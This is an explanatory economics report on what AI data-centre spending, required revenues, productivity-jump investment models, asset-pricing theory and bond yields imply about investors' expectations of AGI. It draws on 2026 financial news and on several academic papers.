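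Recent accounts suggest that the assumed early margins are optimistic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter. Operating margins differ from cash margins, but this is far below the assumed −10%. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect Anthropic to generate cash over a full year until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. In the reference case, it does so in year three. Early losses matter less than the discount rate, though. When Peterson gave both companies five years of negative cash flow and a sixth at zero, their joint requirement rose by only about 10%.

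The valuations have also risen. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar securities, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). With these valuations and Peterson's other reference assumptions, the equation gives a joint requirement of about $4.3 trillion.

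To show what adoption this would take, Peterson compares the original requirement with hypothetical totals for global spending on AI software and services in 2036. If the world spends $5 trillion, the two companies need 56% of it in the reference case and 15% in the most favourable one. If it spends $2 trillion, the reference case is impossible because they would need 140% of the total. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI only $52.8 billion a year, leaving about $1.27 trillion to come from customers who pay by usage.

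Peterson treats the valuations as targets and does not claim that investors expect these revenues. He thinks some investors may be counting on other income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps to discover, or stakes in businesses that use AI. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing and payment by results, and the company already sells advertising. But a consulting business the size of Accenture would generate only about 3% of the yearly cash that either company needs by the end of the reference case.

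### Comparing the requirements with current revenue

Adding the revenue that AI developers need to the profit that data-centre owners need would count some money twice, because the developers pay the owners out of what their customers pay them. Current revenue can be double-counted in the same way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and resell its Claude models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If a customer spends $100 on Claude through one of their marketplaces, Anthropic records $100 of revenue. It might then spend $55 of that on computing, which a cloud company also records as revenue. The two companies' figures would add up to $155, although the customer spent only $100.

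For the data-centre owners, the relevant figure is cloud revenue. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports Azure's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and notes that this was the first time Microsoft had published the figure in dollars. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion, up 39% in a year, and Google's took in $30.7 billion, up 103%, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Together, the three had revenue of about $110 billion in the quarter, or $440 billion at an annual rate. The larger "Microsoft Cloud" figure of $63.9 billion, in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, includes Azure and other products such as office software.

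That $440 billion is a little under half of the $953 billion of revenue in the illustration with running costs at 30%. Combined revenue grew by 56% over the year, and two more years at that pace would bring it to about $1.06 trillion. Some of this revenue has to pay for equipment the companies bought before 2024, so not all of it can count towards the newer stock. But the newer stock includes all of Meta's and Oracle's purchases, and the three clouds' figures leave out the revenue from those.

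A more serious doubt is whether the money comes from customers or investors. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were more than twice its revenue. When it spends investors' money on computing, cloud companies' revenue rises without a matching rise in what people will pay for AI. Contracts for future revenue raise the same doubt. Microsoft's grew by 73% in a year to $677 billion, but such contracts depend partly on promises by AI developers such as Anthropic, which has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

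Customers' payments to the developers are closer to the final demand that Cahn had in mind. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. OpenAI's was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target and no higher than in September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so their total of $131 billion is approximate. If equipment lasts five years, Cahn's $1.5 trillion for the 2026 purchases comes to $300 billion a year, more than twice that total. Other companies, including the hyperscalers, also sell AI but do not publish comparable figures.

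### From required revenue to a belief in AGI

People who infer a belief in AGI from the spending argue that the companies' finance departments can do this arithmetic too, so if the spending pays off only in a transformed economy, the companies must expect one. Cahn's 2025 essay made a similar argument, but by July 2026 Cahn saw a clearer path to recovering the money because AI coding tools were selling so well.

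Suppose the full $667 billion had to come from savings on US wages. If data-centre owners keep a third of the savings, the total must be about $2 trillion, which is 24% of the wages that AI could affect and about 14% of all US wages. That does not require AI that can do most of the work, but it is roughly 6% of US output, or about ten times the productivity gain that Daron Acemoglu projected for a decade in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). If the owners keep only a tenth, the savings must be about 47% of all US wages, a level that starts to look like AGI. The same spending can therefore imply fast but ordinary adoption or something close to full automation, depending on the owners' share of the savings, which nobody has measured for AI.

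Wages are also too narrow a base for estimating AI revenue. All US software developers cost their employers about $420–450 billion a year, so a supplier that replaced them all and kept a third of the savings would earn at most $150 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic already take in nearly that much, and companies still employ developers. Some of that revenue comes from other countries, personal subscriptions, and businesses that use AI to do more work rather than spend less on wages. If customers abroad supplied half of the required savings, the required savings in US wages would fall from 24% to 12%.

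Advertising can pay for computing even if AI doesn't reduce employers' wage costs. ChatGPT's advertising has reportedly reached $3 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Google's search business is much larger, earning $63.4 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Business Standard. Its growth slowed to 12%, from 19% at the start of the year, as users turned to AI summaries instead of links, and Google is now putting more advertisements in the summaries. If Google's AI spending prevented the loss of a tenth of its search revenue, it would preserve about $25 billion a year, none of which would show up as growth or as AI revenue. A company might well spend heavily to protect a business of that size while thinking AGI was decades away.

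The required figure is only a threshold, like the 11.8% for the hypothetical data centre, and the companies may expect to earn far more. They decided on the $1.67 trillion of purchases year by year, based on what they knew at the time. Money already spent doesn't affect whether the next data centre will be profitable.

Turning the threshold into a probability takes two more numbers: the gross profit the equipment would earn each year without AGI, G_N, and with it, G_A. If a dollar is worth the same in both cases, the break-even probability is

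p = (667 − G_N)/(G_A − G_N).

| Yearly gross profit without AGI (invented) | Yearly gross profit with AGI (invented) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $2,000 billion | 21.6% |
| $500 billion | $2,000 billion | 11.1% |
| $500 billion | $1,000 billion | 33.4% |
| $667 billion or more | any higher figure | 0% |

As with the invented data centre, higher earnings without AGI lower the implied probability. In the third row, competition passes most of the gains from AGI on to customers. Owners then earn less from AGI, so a company would build because of AGI only if it thought AGI fairly likely. If competition held owners' profit below $667 billion even with AGI, the equipment would not pay for itself, and a company certain of AGI would have no reason to buy it.

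## What belief does an investment model recover from the spending data?

A revenue target is what the companies' equipment must earn, which may differ from what the companies expect it to earn. An analyst can estimate the expectation by assuming that companies invest until the next dollar would no longer pay for itself, then working out what they must believe for their actual spending to be the right amount. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, does this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Jessica Wachter is a professor of finance at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72.

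The paper concludes that the spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. It also gives probabilities of further jumps in productivity, but these are not derived from the spending data, and none is a probability of AGI.

### A model with rare jumps in productivity

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector, which stands for the five companies, and a sector for everything else. Output Y in each sector depends on its capital K, meaning its buildings and machines, and on its productivity z:

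Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3).

Doubling capital while productivity stays the same raises output by only 26%, so each extra dollar of equipment earns less than the one before. Output doubles if productivity and capital both double.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI sector's productivity stays the same in most years but occasionally jumps by a factor J. They adapted this from models of rare economic disasters. In some of those models, a disaster reduces productivity and capital in the same proportion, so the surviving firms have no reason to change their investment. A jump in AI productivity adds no capital, so companies suddenly own much less equipment than they could profitably use, and they rush to buy more.

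The companies must choose next year's capital before they know whether a jump will come. Write p for the probability of a jump next year, r for the required return and δ for depreciation. The companies keep buying equipment until they expect the last dollar of it to earn exactly its user cost:

(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) × Ω(p) = r + δ, where Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p × J^(2/3).

Economists call this the first-order condition for capital. The left side is what the companies expect the last dollar of capital to earn in a year. The term Ω(p) equals 1 if the companies rule out a jump, and it rises with p because equipment already in place when a jump comes will earn more. Wachter and Wachter set r at 15% and δ at 25%, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents a year.

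Suppose productivity jumps by a factor of 2.69 and the companies expect no more jumps. With their old capital, an extra dollar of equipment would now earn 77 cents a year. They keep buying until that falls back to 40 cents, which happens when their capital has also grown by a factor of 2.69.

Solving the condition for K before and after a jump gives the paper's capital-ratio proposition:

K after / K before = J × (Ω after / Ω before)^1.5.

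The user cost appears in both amounts of capital and cancels out, but only if it was the same before and after the jump. In that case, an analyst who knows how much the companies' desired capital has grown, and who assumes that p has not changed, can find J without knowing what return investors require, which is hard to observe.

### From $2.45 trillion of spending to a factor of 2.7

The five companies' combined capex was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023. Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year, in which the companies bought just enough to replace what had worn out. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, $155 billion of replacements implies a stock of 155/0.25, or $620 billion.

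Over 2024–2027 they count $2,452 billion of spending, part of it forecast, and they interpret it as the response to a single jump in productivity that happened before 2024. In the simplest version of the model, the companies make up the whole shortfall in the first year and spend the next three replacing what wears out:

2,452 = (620J − 0.75 × 620) + 3 × 0.25 × 620J,

so J = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 = 2.69.

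| Year | Actual or forecast spending | Spending in the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | $1,202 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $417 billion |
| 2026 | $755 billion | $417 billion |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion | $417 billion |

The two columns have the same total, but the model puts most of the spending at the start, while the companies put most of it at the end. Because equipment bought in 2027 has had little time to wear out, adding up the actual and forecast purchases year by year, with 25% depreciation, gives $2.16 trillion of capital at the end of 2027 instead of the model's $1.67 trillion. The $2.16 trillion is 3.5 times the starting stock. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for calculations that put the catch-up later. The later timing also raises the gross profit the equipment must earn, from $667 billion a year to about $865 billion.

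The factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, as Jessica Wachter stressed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026). She said the companies' earnings must rise by roughly the same factor to justify the investment, and should do so by 2030. Productivity here means whatever lets the same capital earn more money. A better AI model would raise it, but so would a shortage of cloud computing that let the companies charge more for the servers they already own.

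Wachter and Wachter also ran the calculation for each company separately.

| Company | Capex in 2022 | Capex in 2024–2027 | Implied jump in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |
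| All five | $155 billion | $2,452 billion | 2.7 |

Oracle's and Amazon's factors differ partly because of their starting points, so the gap doesn't show that Oracle is three times as optimistic about AI. Oracle was a small cloud company in 2022, so almost any serious expansion would be very large relative to its starting capital. Using its 2023 fiscal year, when it spent $8.7 billion, as the normal year lowers its factor from 6.1 to 3.7. Amazon's factor is low partly because its 2022 spending included warehouses for its retail business.

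Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that counting non-AI spending as AI investment makes their estimate too low. If half of the five companies' 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continued at the same level afterwards, removing it from every year would raise the combined factor from 2.7 to 4.4.

### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation so far does not include the probability of a future jump. Wachter and Wachter set that probability at almost zero before 2028, 50% in each of 2028 and 2029, and about 4% in each later year. Each jump is the same size as the first and occurs the year after the companies assess its probability.

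The paper uses a probability of 50% because a coin toss is the most uncertain kind of yes-or-no event. Jessica Wachter said on the conference call that "nobody knows" what AI will do and that a coin toss was the best way to model this. Two tosses produce the paper's three scenarios. The model leaves out any benefit that cheaper AI brings to the rest of the economy.

| Scenario | Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Gain in GDP from AI | AI sector's share of output |
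|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

The host of the call wondered whether 30% might be more realistic. That would make the three probabilities 49%, 42% and 9%, but the estimate of 2.7 would stay the same. The model's spending up to 2027 would also stay the same, because the companies in the model don't anticipate the change in 2028. The model would fit the data equally well with the coin set at 5% or 95%.

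Assuming a 50% chance of a jump each year is also less neutral than it sounds, because over two years it gives a 75% chance of at least one more jump by 2030. If the most uncertain assumption is instead a 50% chance of another jump over the whole two years, the yearly probability is about 29%.

The 4% comes from stock market data. In May 2026, the dividend yield of the S&P 500 (yearly dividends as a share of stock prices) was 1.06%. Shareholders' return is roughly the dividend yield plus the growth of dividends, so if they require about 8% a year after inflation, dividends must grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter then calculate how often jumps must occur for the AI sector to grow at that rate on average. Each jump adds 169% to productivity, so if p is the yearly probability of a jump, 1.69p = 7% and p is about 4%.

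This attributes all the growth that investors expect from 500 companies, including banks and oil producers, to jumps in AI. Elsewhere in the paper, Wachter and Wachter assume that the economy would grow by 2.5% a year even without AI. Subtracting that from the 7% brings the yearly probability of a jump below 3%. The long-run probability also can't be much higher in the model, because at a required return of 15%, anything above about 9% a year would make the companies' value infinite. This is why the 50% lasts only two years.

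A jump in the model also falls far short of AGI. The first one, which Wachter and Wachter think the companies have already seen, eventually raises the AI sector's share of output from about 3% to 8%. The closest thing to AGI in the paper is a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. The AI sector would need about three more jumps to produce that much. The model allows at most two by 2030, which rules out Amodei's outcome before 2031, however much the companies spend.

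The invented data centre costs 100 and is worth 60 without AGI. Wachter and Wachter would explain the decision to build it by a rise in its value without AGI. If recent progress has raised that value to 100, a company will build the data centre whatever it thinks about AGI.

### How much does the estimate depend on its assumptions?

**No expected jump before 2028.** Wachter and Wachter assume that companies spend until 2027 as though another jump were almost impossible, then suddenly consider it as likely as not. They admit this is unrealistic but keep the assumption because it makes the calculation transparent, and they argue that very few people foresaw AI's growth in 2024. But they also cite a Metaculus question whose median date for AGI was about 2028, and executives can read such forecasts. In their slides, they accept that some of the spending, such as that tied to supply contracts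 for 2027, may anticipate future jumps. If companies already saw a 50% chance of another jump of the same size, they would want 1.78 times as much capital as otherwise, and the past jump needed to explain their spending would fall from 2.7 to 1.5.

Spending after 2027 would help to separate these explanations. In the simple model, if the companies were only catching up with a past jump, they would spend $417 billion a year on replacements once they had finished. If they gave another jump a 50% chance in 2028, they would spend $1,715 billion that year. Oracle expects its capital spending to decline in fiscal 2029, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. That would fit a company that had caught up, but Oracle may have to slow its spending anyway, because it has promised investors that it will raise no more than $20 billion of additional funding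 through fiscal 2030.

The $1,090 billion for 2027, 44% of the four-year total, is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, based on the companies' contracts, leases and recent growth. None of the five companies had issued formal guidance for 2027. In October 2026, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would likely spend a combined trillion dollars. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for those four is $985 billion. Alphabet expects a significant increase but gave no figure, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

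Microsoft's $250 billion is harder to support. It would require an average of $62.5 billion a quarter, but the company expected to spend a little over $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and more in the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Wachter and Wachter also relied on Microsoft's growing total of leases that had not yet begun, which reached $196.6 billion in March. They expected these leases to count as capex when they started, but many future leases will not because of Microsoft's accounting change in July.

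The paper's $105 billion figure for Oracle does not follow from the method it describes. Wachter and Wachter say they averaged spending of about $68 billion in fiscal 2027 and $85–95 billion in fiscal 2028, which gives about $79 billion. Oracle's more recent figures are closer to $105 billion, though. Stan (2026), in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, reported that Oracle spent $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion. Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* reported that the company forecast $70 billion for fiscal 2027, plus $20–25 billion of prepayments for components.

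Errors of this size hardly affect the combined result. If the five companies spend no more in 2027 than the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the implied jump is 2.4. Bank of America thinks hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), which would imply a jump of 2.8. Adding xAI and smaller data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, which Wachter and Wachter leave out of their main calculation, gives about 2.9.

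Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies compete until the last dollar of investment earns only its user cost, leaving no economic profit on it. They consider this cautious, because a company that expected to earn more on that dollar would need to believe in a larger jump. But a constant profit margin would cancel out of the capital ratio, as the user cost does, so the assumption matters only if the margin has changed.

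Suppose that in 2022 the companies stopped investing when the last dollar still earned 20% more than its user cost, to avoid pushing down their own prices. If competition over AI has since eliminated that margin, they would want 1.31 times as much capital even if productivity had not improved, and the implied jump would fall to about 2.0. If they instead started with no margin and now require 20%, the implied jump would rise to 3.5. Jessica Wachter said on the call that the companies are "viciously competing", but accepted that some have behaved like monopolists and may do so again.

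The required return drops out of the capital ratio only if it stays the same. If it fell from 15% to 10%, the user cost would fall from 40% to 35%, and the companies would want (0.40/0.35)^1.5 = 1.22 times as much capital. Productivity would then have to explain only a 2.69/1.22 = 2.2-fold increase in their capital. The table repeats the calculation for other returns, starting from 15% before the jump in each case.

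| Required return after the jump | Effect on desired capital | Implied jump in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.22 | 2.2 |
| 15% | × 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 20% | × 0.84 | 3.2 |
| 25% | × 0.72 | 3.8 |

Wachter and Wachter argue that the required return has probably risen, if it has changed at all, which would make 2.7 too low. In their model, the prospect of further jumps makes the future less certain, so investors want more compensation for holding shares. A lower required return also could not explain the spending on its own, because it would have to fall to about −4% for the companies to want 2.69 times as much capital without any gain in productivity.

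Depreciation also matters because it determines both the starting capital and the amount that companies must replace. In an appendix, Wachter and Wachter treat a third of the capital as buildings and power equipment that lose 5% of their value a year and the rest as computing equipment that loses 20%. This lowers average depreciation to 15%, which raises the starting capital to $1,033 billion and reduces the implied jump to 2.2. They keep 2.7 as their main estimate even in this case, because they regard the jump as a real change in productivity that should not depend on an accounting assumption. But the 2.7 estimate itself assumes 25% depreciation. If depreciation is 15% and the required return also fell from 15% to 10%, the implied jump is only 1.7.

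Wachter and Wachter's *AI transition calculator* lets readers change the inputs in a spreadsheet. Most of the changes above leave the implied jump between about 2 and 4. This range is wide for an estimate of productivity, but even its lower end means that the companies believe their AI capital has become far more valuable. Only the assumption about future jumps affects what one can infer about AGI, and the spending data cannot be used to check it.

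### Bubbles, over-investment and cautious managers

Wachter and Wachter present the 2.7 as the jump managers believe has happened, and accept that the managers may be wrong. They compare the spending with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more cable than customers then needed. If AI turns out to be less useful than managers think, the investments will lose money and some companies may go bankrupt. Jessica Wachter added on the call that the cables eventually became useful, and she warned against "overlearning" from that episode, since companies can also invest too little.

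Share prices could drive such a boom even if managers were not overoptimistic about the technology. The economist Caballero describes a model in which overvalued shares encourage companies to build. Investors lose money when prices fall, even if the technology is real and the equipment remains in use. An analyst who applied Wachter and Wachter's formula to that boom would mistake part of the overvaluation for a belief about productivity.

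In their slides, Wachter and Wachter call 2.7 a lower bound on the productivity jump managers expect, because it assumes no economic profit. They also call it an upper bound on the true jump, because managers may be too optimistic. The second claim doesn't follow if the first is right, since managers could expect a jump of 4 and be too optimistic, while the true jump is 3, still above 2.7.

Companies may also overbuild because each hopes to take customers from the others. Wachter and Wachter respond that even if each company acted as though it would be the only survivor, the separate calculations would still imply jumps of 2.0 to 6.1. This does little to answer the objection, because the combined figure of 2.7 is an average of the five companies' figures, weighted by their starting capital. If rivalry has inflated the combined figure, it has inflated the separate figures too.

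Wachter and Wachter also give reasons why companies might invest too little. Managers may dislike risk, stick to familiar plans or prefer a quiet life, and such a manager would need to believe in a larger jump to spend the same amount. They note that their estimates are modest next to some executives' public predictions, such as Musk's forecast in May 2026 that the economy would double in five or six years. They do not estimate how much caution reduces spending, so it is unclear whether its effect outweighs that of optimism.

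All of this assumes that the companies are trying to earn a return. When a listener asked whether the paper assumes the investments are rational, Jessica Wachter agreed that it does. She thinks the assumption is reasonable because the largest American companies have allocated their capital well over the past 20 years. If they were investing without thinking about the future, she said, "that would be a problem for our story". The model also leaves out the possibility of a government bailout, which could make a company willing to build even if it expected a smaller jump.

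## How does the price of risk change the implied probability?

Wachter and Wachter take as given a required return of 15% a year on AI investment. Part of that return compensates investors for risk, and how much they require depends on whether the investment pays off when they are rich or when they are poor, either of which could result from AGI. If a company invests on its shareholders' behalf, the 11.8% break-even probability for the hypothetical data centre therefore reflects the price of risk as well as the company's belief, and the probability it actually believes could be much higher or lower than 11.8%.

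### From a price to a probability

Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1% chance of burning down this year. Insurance against the fire pays $3,000 on average, but the owner may be willing to pay $3,600 for it because the money would come when she had just lost her house. Shares in a luxury hotel pay best in a boom, when their owners already have plenty, so investors buy them only for less than their average payout.

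Now imagine two tickets. One pays a dollar if AGI arrives within the data centre's working life, and the other pays a dollar if it does not. Write p for the real-world probability of AGI, meaning the chance investors actually give it. The tickets cost p·m_A and (1 − p)·m_N, where m_A and m_N are what investors would pay today for a dollar in each world if they were sure that world would come. Economists call this set of values the stochastic discount factor. Anyone who holds both tickets is certain of a dollar, so the two prices add up to the price of a safe dollar. The AGI ticket's share of that total is

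q = p·m_A / [p·m_A + (1 − p)·m_N].

This is the risk-neutral probability, the belief that would make the prices fair to someone who did not mind risk. Writing w for m_A/m_N, the value of an AGI-world dollar relative to the other kind, and solving for p gives

p = q / [q + w(1 − q)].

In the running example, let 400 and 60 be the data centre's earnings discounted at the safe interest rate. Adding a risk premium to that rate would count the same risk twice, since w now accounts for it. The break-even figure of 11.8% is then a value of q. The real-world probability is 21% if a dollar in the AGI world is worth half a dollar in the other, and 6.3% if it is worth two dollars.

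The weight w enters the algebra in the same way as k, the value of a dollar to the company after AGI, but economists have a standard way to estimate w. They often assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is a person's consumption and γ measures aversion to risk. If γ is 2, someone who consumes 10% more values an extra dollar about 17% less. Under this assumption, w = (c_A/c_N)^(−γ), where c_A and c_N are investors' consumption with and without AGI.

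| Investors' consumption with AGI, relative to without | Break-even real-world probability, γ = 2 | Break-even real-world probability, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | 60% | 94% |
| 1.5 times | 23% | 40% |
| The same | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.75 times | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Half | 3.2% | 0.8% |

The data centre costs and earns the same in every row. In the top row, AGI raises consumption by roughly as much as five years of 30% growth would, compared with five years at 2%. Investors would then be so rich that another 400 would hardly matter to them, and a company acting for them would build the data centre only if it thought AGI more likely than not. In the bottom row, AGI halves investors' consumption, so the data centre is worth building as insurance even if AGI is very unlikely.

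### Would AGI make investors richer or poorer?

Wachter and Wachter treat AI booms as good times. In their model, shares pay off most when the economy has jumped and shareholders are already better off, which makes the shares risky in the same way as the hotel's. With γ at 3, the prospect of booms raises the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, by about three percentage points. In their most extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 58%. If investors' consumption rose by as much, an extra dollar would be worth about a quarter as much to them as in ordinary times, and the 11.8% would correspond to a real-world probability of about 35%.

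*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, describes the opposite case, in which a household buys public shares but lives largely on its wages. A "singularity" raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The gains go to founders and early investors, whose private stakes the household cannot buy, so it buys public AI shares as the best insurance available. Their dividends more than triple in a singularity, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%.

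With γ at 4, a dollar after the singularity is worth 3.2 times as much to the household as a dollar without it. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. At a 0.1% chance, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. An analyst who ignored the insurance motive would estimate the 1% chance at about 3.1%. The possibility of extinction weakens the effect, because no one would be alive to collect the payoff. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI shares would trade at only 20.5 times dividends.

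Chen compares these ratios with the NASDAQ index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that the match is rough. Some of the NASDAQ's rise reflects growth in earnings, and the S&P 500 contains many of the same AI companies. AI agents wrote most of the paper, but Chen wrote the preface and warns there that one proposition is wrong as written. That proposition concerns whether households would block AI development, so the paper's share prices do not depend on it.

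The two papers disagree mainly about who sets the price. The founders and early investors in Chen's paper do not trade enough public shares to affect it. If the people who do trade are mostly wealthy and expect to gain from AGI, w is below 1 even if most workers lose. A chief executive considering how AGI would affect the company's shareholders could reach a different answer for the founder than for a teachers' pension fund.

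Other risks that come with AI also affect the return investors demand. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, argues that AI makes firms more like growth companies, which tend to earn lower returns, but also exposes them to uncertain regulation, for which investors demand higher returns. An analyst who inferred w from the average return on AI shares would mix these effects with the effect of AGI.

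### Can prices alone reveal the belief?

If we could infer both the probability and the weight from prices, we wouldn't need to settle that disagreement first. The economist Stephen Ross claimed in *The Recovery Theorem* (2015) that this is possible under certain conditions.

Ross assumed that the economy moves between a fixed number of states and that the chance of each move depends only on the current state. He also assumed that a dollar has a definite worth in each state, h, apart from a constant yearly discount δ. Today's price, in state i, of a dollar to be paid next year in state j is then

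P_ij = δ × (h_j/h_i) × f_ij,

where f_ij is the real-world probability of moving from i to j. The probabilities of all the moves out of any state must add up to one, so the sum of P_ij/h_j over all j must equal δ/h_i. There is one such equation for each state. If the economy can get from every state to every other, a theorem about matrices with no negative entries guarantees that only one set of positive h's solves them all, up to scale. Once the h's and δ are known, the probabilities follow.

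Suppose the chance of a bad year in an economy is 20% after a good year and 50% after a bad one. A dollar is worth 1.25 times as much in a bad year as in a good one, and δ is 0.95. After a good year, a ticket on a bad year costs 23.75 cents and a ticket on a good year costs 76 cents, so the risk-neutral probability of a bad year is 23.8%. After a bad year, a ticket on a bad year costs 47.5 cents and a ticket on a good year costs 38 cents. Ross's equations recover the 1.25 ratio and the true 20% probability from those four prices.

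Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman replied in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016) that Ross's method generally recovers a distorted belief. The value investors place on a future dollar can have a part that fades, such as the effect of a bad year, and a part that lasts, such as the effect of a permanent rise in income. Ross's equations leave out the lasting part, so its effect is absorbed into the probabilities. The recovered belief is right only if lasting changes carry no risk, but in many standard models of asset prices they do.

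AGI is close to the worst case for Ross's method. Suppose that every year has the same chance of an AI breakthrough that permanently raises incomes, whatever happened the year before. A ticket on a breakthrough next year then costs the same whether or not there was one last year. Ross's equations therefore imply that a dollar is worth the same in both states, and they return the risk-neutral probability unchanged. An analyst who put in a risk-neutral probability of 11.8% would get 11.8% back and might mistake it for the market's real forecast. The method also requires that the economy can return from every state, which fits AGI poorly because few people expect it to be invented and then lost.

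### What interest rates imply about AGI

A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they value future dollars more. Safe bonds avoid this ambiguity because their payments are fixed, so their prices depend only on how much investors value future dollars.

In an essay first posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. Rates were low at the time. Chow and colleagues noted that the American 10-year real rate was 1.6% and that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

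The argument depends on the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, where r is the real rate, ρ measures impatience and includes the risk of death, g is consumption growth, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later checked the link between growth and rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), using inflation-linked bonds from several countries and forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth, and higher 10-year rates tended to precede faster growth over the following decade. But forecasters never expected growth near 30% in any of those countries, so applying the link to AGI means extending it far beyond the data.

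The authors also note that rates may not rise if people care only about keeping up with their neighbours, or if AI keeps inventing goods so attractive that money stays as useful as ever. They add that uncertainty can even lower rates, because people save more when they might end up poorer, as Chen's household would.

Even without these exceptions, a moderate chance of AGI has only a small effect on long-term rates. A safe bond would lose the most if AGI made a dollar worthless to investors, through either abundance or extinction. In that case, a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the bond matures halves the bond's value. Spread over 30 years, that loss adds only 2.3 percentage points to the yearly yield. The table starts from a yield of zero.

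| Chance of AGI before the bond matures | Added to 10-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 25.9 points | 8.0 points |

In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought this ruled out strong confidence among investors in 30% growth within the next few decades, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth. The table supports his first claim only for very high confidence. A 90% chance of AGI within 30 years would add far more than 2.75 percentage points to the rate, but a 50% chance would be consistent with the current rate if it would otherwise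 have been about 0.4%. Shorter bonds are a better test of short timelines, since a 50% chance of AGI within ten years would add seven percentage points.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Bond yields also reflect government debt, central banks and much else. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers have looked at how yields move after AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. They should have risen if investors took the releases to mean faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

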